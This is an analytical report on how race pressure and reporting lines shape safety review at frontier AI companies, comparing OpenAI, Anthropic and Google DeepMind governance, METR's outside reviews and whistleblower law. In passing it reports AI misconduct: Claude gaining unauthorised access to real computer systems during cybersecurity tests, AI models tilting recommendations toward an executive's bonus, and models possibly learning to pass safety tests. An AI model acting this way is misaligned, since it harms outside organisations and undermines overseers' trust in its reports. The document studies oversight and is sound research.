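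How well the model applies to launches depends first on what the company that launches second gets. In the example, latecomers get nothing. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that structural biologists who lost races to publish received less attention than the winners but were only 2.6% less likely to publish. If a company that launches second can still win many customers, it loses less by delaying for a review and has less reason to rush.

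If customers bear part of the harm from a failure, a company has even less reason to review than in Bouvard and Lee's model. But Bouvard and Lee also show that when careful firms gain the customers of firms that fail, other firms' haste can give a company a reason to take care. That reason would not hold if one company's failure discredited the whole industry.

Each firm in their model is also too small to affect the pace. In an industry with a few large companies, one that slows down relieves some of the pressure on the rest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing to build very powerful AI, where a catastrophe at one destroys what all three have at stake. If one laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for the three together, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone.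 The rivals may also be unable to tell that it has slowed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that others see what a company can do internally only after a lag.

Gan's results also suggest a limit to what a stronger safety effort can achieve during a race. In the illustrative scenario, racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If every laboratory raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety research from 5% to 25%, the risk falls to 54%, while a common rule on speed reduces it to 4%. The size of the difference depends on assumed inputs, and Gan models safety research rather than a safety team's review of finished products.

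Evidence suggests that people check their work less when they race. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used a public database with objective quality scores to compare protein-structure projects in the top and bottom tenths for scientific promise. The promising projects attracted more competition, and scientists finished them over two months sooner, at a quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first, which suggests that promising proteins being harder to work on doesn't fully explain it. In a survey experiment, scientists also planned fewer quality checks when Hill and Stein led them to expect more competition. Later teams made up for most of the lost quality by repeating the work, but a safety team can't undo an injury by repeating its tests after launch.

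In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player ahead by 1.5 steps instead of 1 but raised that player's own risk of a setback. In exploratory analysis, participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance the hypothesis that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but raising it from 60% to 90% made no significant difference.

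A safety team can infer that its reviews will get shorter when a rival is about to launch, especially in the most promising markets. If review length depended on the product's danger and did not respond to rivals, that would count against this inference.

### What favours candour

The predictions about the team assume that reviewers care mainly about their standing with the leader or their colleagues, but many people join a safety team because they care about safety. Suppose objecting hurts a reviewer's prospects by 1 unit, preventing a harmful launch is worth 5 units to him, and the probability of harm is 0.31. If the leader is certain to listen, the expected benefit of objecting is about 1.5 units, which exceeds the loss, so he speaks. If she listens only a quarter of the time, the benefit falls to about 0.4 and he keeps quiet. A silent team may therefore care a great deal about safety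 but expect the leader to ignore its objections.

The prediction that confident leaders hear fewer objections could reverse if the reviewer cares about preventing harm. A leader with doubts might hold back a dangerous product anyway, but a confident one will launch it unless somebody objects. The reviewer then has more reason to speak to the confident leader, as long as she is still open to persuasion. He also has reason to report slow harms that nobody would trace to him, and to report them early, while they are easy to repair. But if she knows that he wants more caution than she does, she will discount his warnings more heavily.

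A reviewer who can easily find equally good work elsewhere has less to lose by annoying the leader, so her opinion should influence him less. This works only if other employers judge him for themselves. If they rely on her reference, or have only the information she has, he still has to please her to get another job. Boot and colleagues list the outside market for an analyst's skills among the things that affect his career concerns. Good prospects elsewhere can also lead him to resign instead of arguing, and the team then loses the person most willing to object.

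A reputation outside the firm can also reverse the prediction about confidence. Suppose the reviewer wants the respect of other safety specialists, who think the product is probably dangerous. Objecting makes him look competent to them, and defying a leader who is known to be determined makes him look independent. The leader will hear more objections, but they may tell her little, because he is now leaning towards the specialists' opinion instead of hers. Outsiders improve his honesty more reliably if they can test the launched product themselves. They might then expose a slow-developing harm years before it would otherwise come to light, which gives him a reason not to hide it.

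An AI reviewer has no career to protect, but it may still lean towards a leader who wants to launch. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, found that AI models told that they reported to a chief executive were more likely to recommend cutting investment when the cut would help the executive earn a bonus, even though nobody had instructed them to favour the executive. Disclosing the conflict of interest in general terms did not eliminate the effect, though some changes to the instructions helped.

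Some leaders do want to hear objections. Boot and colleagues open their paper with a story about Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors. When his colleagues all agreed on a decision, he proposed postponing it to give them "time to develop disagreement". A leader like this can reverse the prediction about late warnings if she responds to an early one by paying for a repair or another test, because an early report then no longer means that the reviewer's colleagues lose their project. She can also weaken the effect of her own confidence by collecting opinions before she gives hers.

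A leader's good intentions are not enough to make people speak up. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government project to build highly capable AI, describes the channels that several American agencies provide for staff who disagree with policy. Most of these agencies forbid retaliation, but fear of it has often deterred people from using the channels. The proposal also distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from procedures that try to resolve it. Procedures that try to resolve disagreements should do more to encourage a reviewer who cares about safety, because he has more reason to expect his objection to change something.

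None of these forces removes the pressure from rivals. The firms in Bouvard and Lee's model would like to know which trades are dangerous, but they skip the checks because checking takes too long. A leader in the same position could welcome her safety team's warnings and still give the team too little time to look for dangers.

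## How do AI companies' safety reporting lines compare with the models?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some employees assess the risks of a new AI system and others in the company decide whether to release it. The companies differ more in who oversees that decision and who hears about objections to it.

### Who tests, advises and decides

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), staff report on a system's dangerous capabilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group recommends which safeguards the system needs and can advise delaying a release, but the company's top leadership decides. According to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments, a board committee also oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework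 as still the foundation of its approach.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its own experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues check the draft for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who choose some of the directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' systems being dangerous too, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

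Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves releases, according to Google (2026). Senior managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet, sit on a council that considers the risks of very capable AI. When a system reaches a critical level of capability under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff must make a safety case, an argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. ConductAtlas notes that a corporate governance body must approve this case before general release. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

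| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the system? | Staff, with some outside testers | Staff, with some outside evaluators | Staff, with outside parties where appropriate |
| Who writes the risk assessment? | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| Who decides on release? | Top leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
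| Who oversees the decision? | A board committee that can delay a release | The board and the Trust, which must approve some reports | A council that includes Alphabet directors |
| Who appoints and pays the reviewers? | The company employs the advisory group | The company employs internal reviewers, and the Trust approves external ones | The company employs internal reviewers |
| Who sees recorded disagreement? | Top leadership sees the group's advice | The two deciding executives, then the board and the Trust | Publicly unclear |

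### How the arrangements fit the models

OpenAI's advisory group can stop a release only by persuading the leadership or the board committee. Its members are company leaders themselves, so their future pay and positions depend partly on the people they advise. Boot and colleagues expect weaker reviewers to lean towards a confident leader's opinion under these conditions. But senior insiders also understand the product well, which an outside reviewer may not.

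Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares in the decision, so he has more power than an adviser. The policy does not specify what happens if he and the chief executive disagree. AI Productivity reported that in 2024 the post passed from one co-founder to another, Jared Kaplan, who was also chief science officer. A co-founder is hard to dismiss, so he has less to fear from objecting. He also has a large stake in the company's success, unlike the risk manager in Kishore's model, whose pay gives him no reason to gamble.

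Sending the internal feedback to the board follows the models more closely, because a leader cannot protect her reputation by launching despite a warning that her board has also seen. But the rule may discourage written criticism, and the board receives the feedback only after the executives have decided. Anthropic also promises to show the complete report to at least 200 employees. Some of them will know the test results and can tell whether the report describes them fairly.

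Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to him. A board member receives complaints about the officer's own conduct. Anthropic's revised reporting policy, published in March 2026, also lets staff make informal inquiries. These channels help a reviewer who fears retaliation for reporting a breach, but they do less for one who thinks the company has underestimated a danger, because the policy leaves that judgement to the two executives.

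Such disagreements may become more common. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it was finding it harder to rule out that its systems had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. When assessments are more subjective, a reviewer who disagrees has less hard information to offer.

The policy doesn't require executives to record their own estimates before they read the risk report, as an integrity contract would. It also doesn't require reviewers' forecasts to be scored against outcomes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's systems as of summer 2026, includes a review of its misalignment assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own AI system. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic could test Claude for the loyalty to a superior that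 So and Imas found in AI models by giving it the same draft each time and varying whom it is told it reports to.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its systems reached the next level of capability. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace.

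OpenAI made a similar allowance in 2025. It may change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI says its own safeguards would still be more protective than the competitor's.

Both companies' reasoning resembles the race in Bouvard and Lee's model, where a firm does best to check carefully only if the others do. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable system and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether such a promise applies.

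Under the old promise, a reviewer who showed that a system had reached the next level without adequate safeguards could invoke a rule that required a pause. Under the rewritten policy, the reviewer has to persuade executives who weigh the risks against the benefits. But many colleagues would rather not see a report with a finding that automatically halts the company's main work. The more flexible policy may therefore make reviewers more willing to report that a system has crossed a threshold, even though the report does less to stop it.

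Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, counts the rewrite among several signs that Anthropic has put speed before caution. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility and lists decisions that cost the company money, including strong restrictions on biological information and a delay to Mythos, one of its most capable systems. He also concedes that the company handled some of Calvin's other examples badly, including a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude broke into other organisations' computers. The company later retreated from that letter.

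### What staff have said

The best-known complaints by staff date from 2024 and concern OpenAI. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling future AI systems, resigned that May and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do. In July the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before knowing the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

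If that account is right, the testers knew what the leadership wanted before they had anything to report. This fits the models' prediction about confident leaders, but the public account does not show whether any tester softened a finding, and a team can report hurried tests honestly.

OpenAI had also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped this practice in May 2024, after the practice became public, and in the same month announced the board committee that can delay releases. Anthropic's current policy rules out non-disparagement clauses that would stop people from raising safety concerns.

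Complaints about rushed testing continued after these changes. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Both accounts could be true, since automation shortens a review without weakening it if the tests cover the same dangers. But some dangers show up only after people have worked with a system for weeks.

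Anthropic, by contrast, has reported a delay that it said allowed better testing. Its 2024 review of the first year of its policy found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. This gave testers more time for each evaluation, but a system could also change more between evaluations.

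Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have also recently reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. Safety concerns can therefore delay commercially valuable work, at least once the danger is visible, but a reviewer who warns about something that has not yet happened has a harder case to make.

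### What an outside reviewer could see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and an internal review, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) also includes the internal review, published under the names of the two employees who wrote it. Publishing their names gives reviewers a reputation to protect outside the company, though it may also make them more careful about what they criticise.

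METR had less information to work from in October 2026. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments and kept all its conclusions.

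The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. Their main reason, unlike Anthropic's, was that the systems were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They had less faith in the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

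Examples that Anthropic included only in the internal version of its report led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its systems was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, even if they reached the same conclusion about the overall risk.

Anthropic discloses each redaction, so readers know when it has withheld information. This removes the doubt that lets a sender hide bad news in Dye's model, where the receiver can't tell whether the sender has anything to report. But readers still cannot assume the worst about every redaction, since some protect trade secrets or keep dangerous information from people who would misuse it.

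METR's access has since improved. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require redactions.

The first results appeared in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the systems of July 2026 had been low, but thought it plausible that those systems had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,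 to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what it had to leave out.

The new arrangement therefore gives METR much more hard information, but most of it reaches the public as cheap talk. Readers cannot check the evidence, so they have to rely on METR's competence and independence.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic's policy bars formal external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, but a reviewer who depends on the company for access could still lose that access by annoying it.

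METR's published disagreements are evidence that it doesn't simply approve what it is shown. In May 2026, for example, it found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR 2026). It later updated its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make. But Morris's model implies that a reviewer may criticise a company just to avoid looking too close to it, so published disagreements don't prove independence.

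Outside inspection can also help a company learn about itself. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR later found a fourth incident in a set the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The prospect of inspection also led the loan officers studied by Hertzberg and colleagues to report bad news, though Anthropic attributes its own omission to its search method.

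External reviewers may find a serious flaw only after people are already using the system, which limits what these reviews can prevent. Anthropic does not publish a risk report with every release, and it sends the report to formal external reviewers at about the same time as to the board, after the executives have approved it. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the external review before the board considers the report.

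### Legal protection for staff

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most advanced AI systems. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the authorities or to a superior. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

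The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former workers as well as employees. In the US, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers nationwide.

These laws reduce the penalty for delivering bad news, so they help most where people keep quiet out of fear. They do little about the mechanism in the sunflower model, where a leader sincerely concludes from a warning that the reviewer is not very able and promotes someone else. She may not think of this as retaliation, and it would be hard to prove in court that it was. SB 53's special protection also centres on staff who handle safety risks, so it may not cover many of the engineers who build a system.

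### Reading the public record

Public disputes are a poor guide to how often companies overrule their reviewers. Suppose two companies each launch 50 systems and overrule every objection. At the first, staff object privately to 20 launches, and one objection in 20 becomes public. At the second, staff object to four launches, and half of the objections become public. The second company has two public disputes and the first has one, although the first overruled five times as many objections. A company whose reviewers had learned to agree with the leader would have no public disputes.

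Former employees who speak out are also unusual in that they cared enough about the issue to resign or could afford to. Those who adjusted their reports to keep their jobs have no reason to say so. Companies publicise the launches they delayed and have less reason to mention the ones they hurried.

Even a well-documented dispute may not involve any yes-men. A reviewer and a leader with different priors can see the same warning and still disagree about a launch. If the reviewer resigns, he can truthfully say that the company launched despite his warning, and the leader can truthfully say that she considered it and disagreed. Such disagreements are plausible in AI safety, where competent people can reach very different estimates from the same results. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that training may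 simply have taught them to do well on the tests.

Some of the evidence also fits poorly with a simple story of suppression. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses several embarrassing disclosures in the August report, including that Anthropic had trained Claude directly on misaligned behaviour and had let AI agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring. Somebody at Anthropic reported these problems, and the executives approved a document that described them. The disclosures are good evidence that bad news can reach executives at Anthropic once there is a record of what happened, but weaker evidence about doubts that a reviewer could not document and kept to himself.
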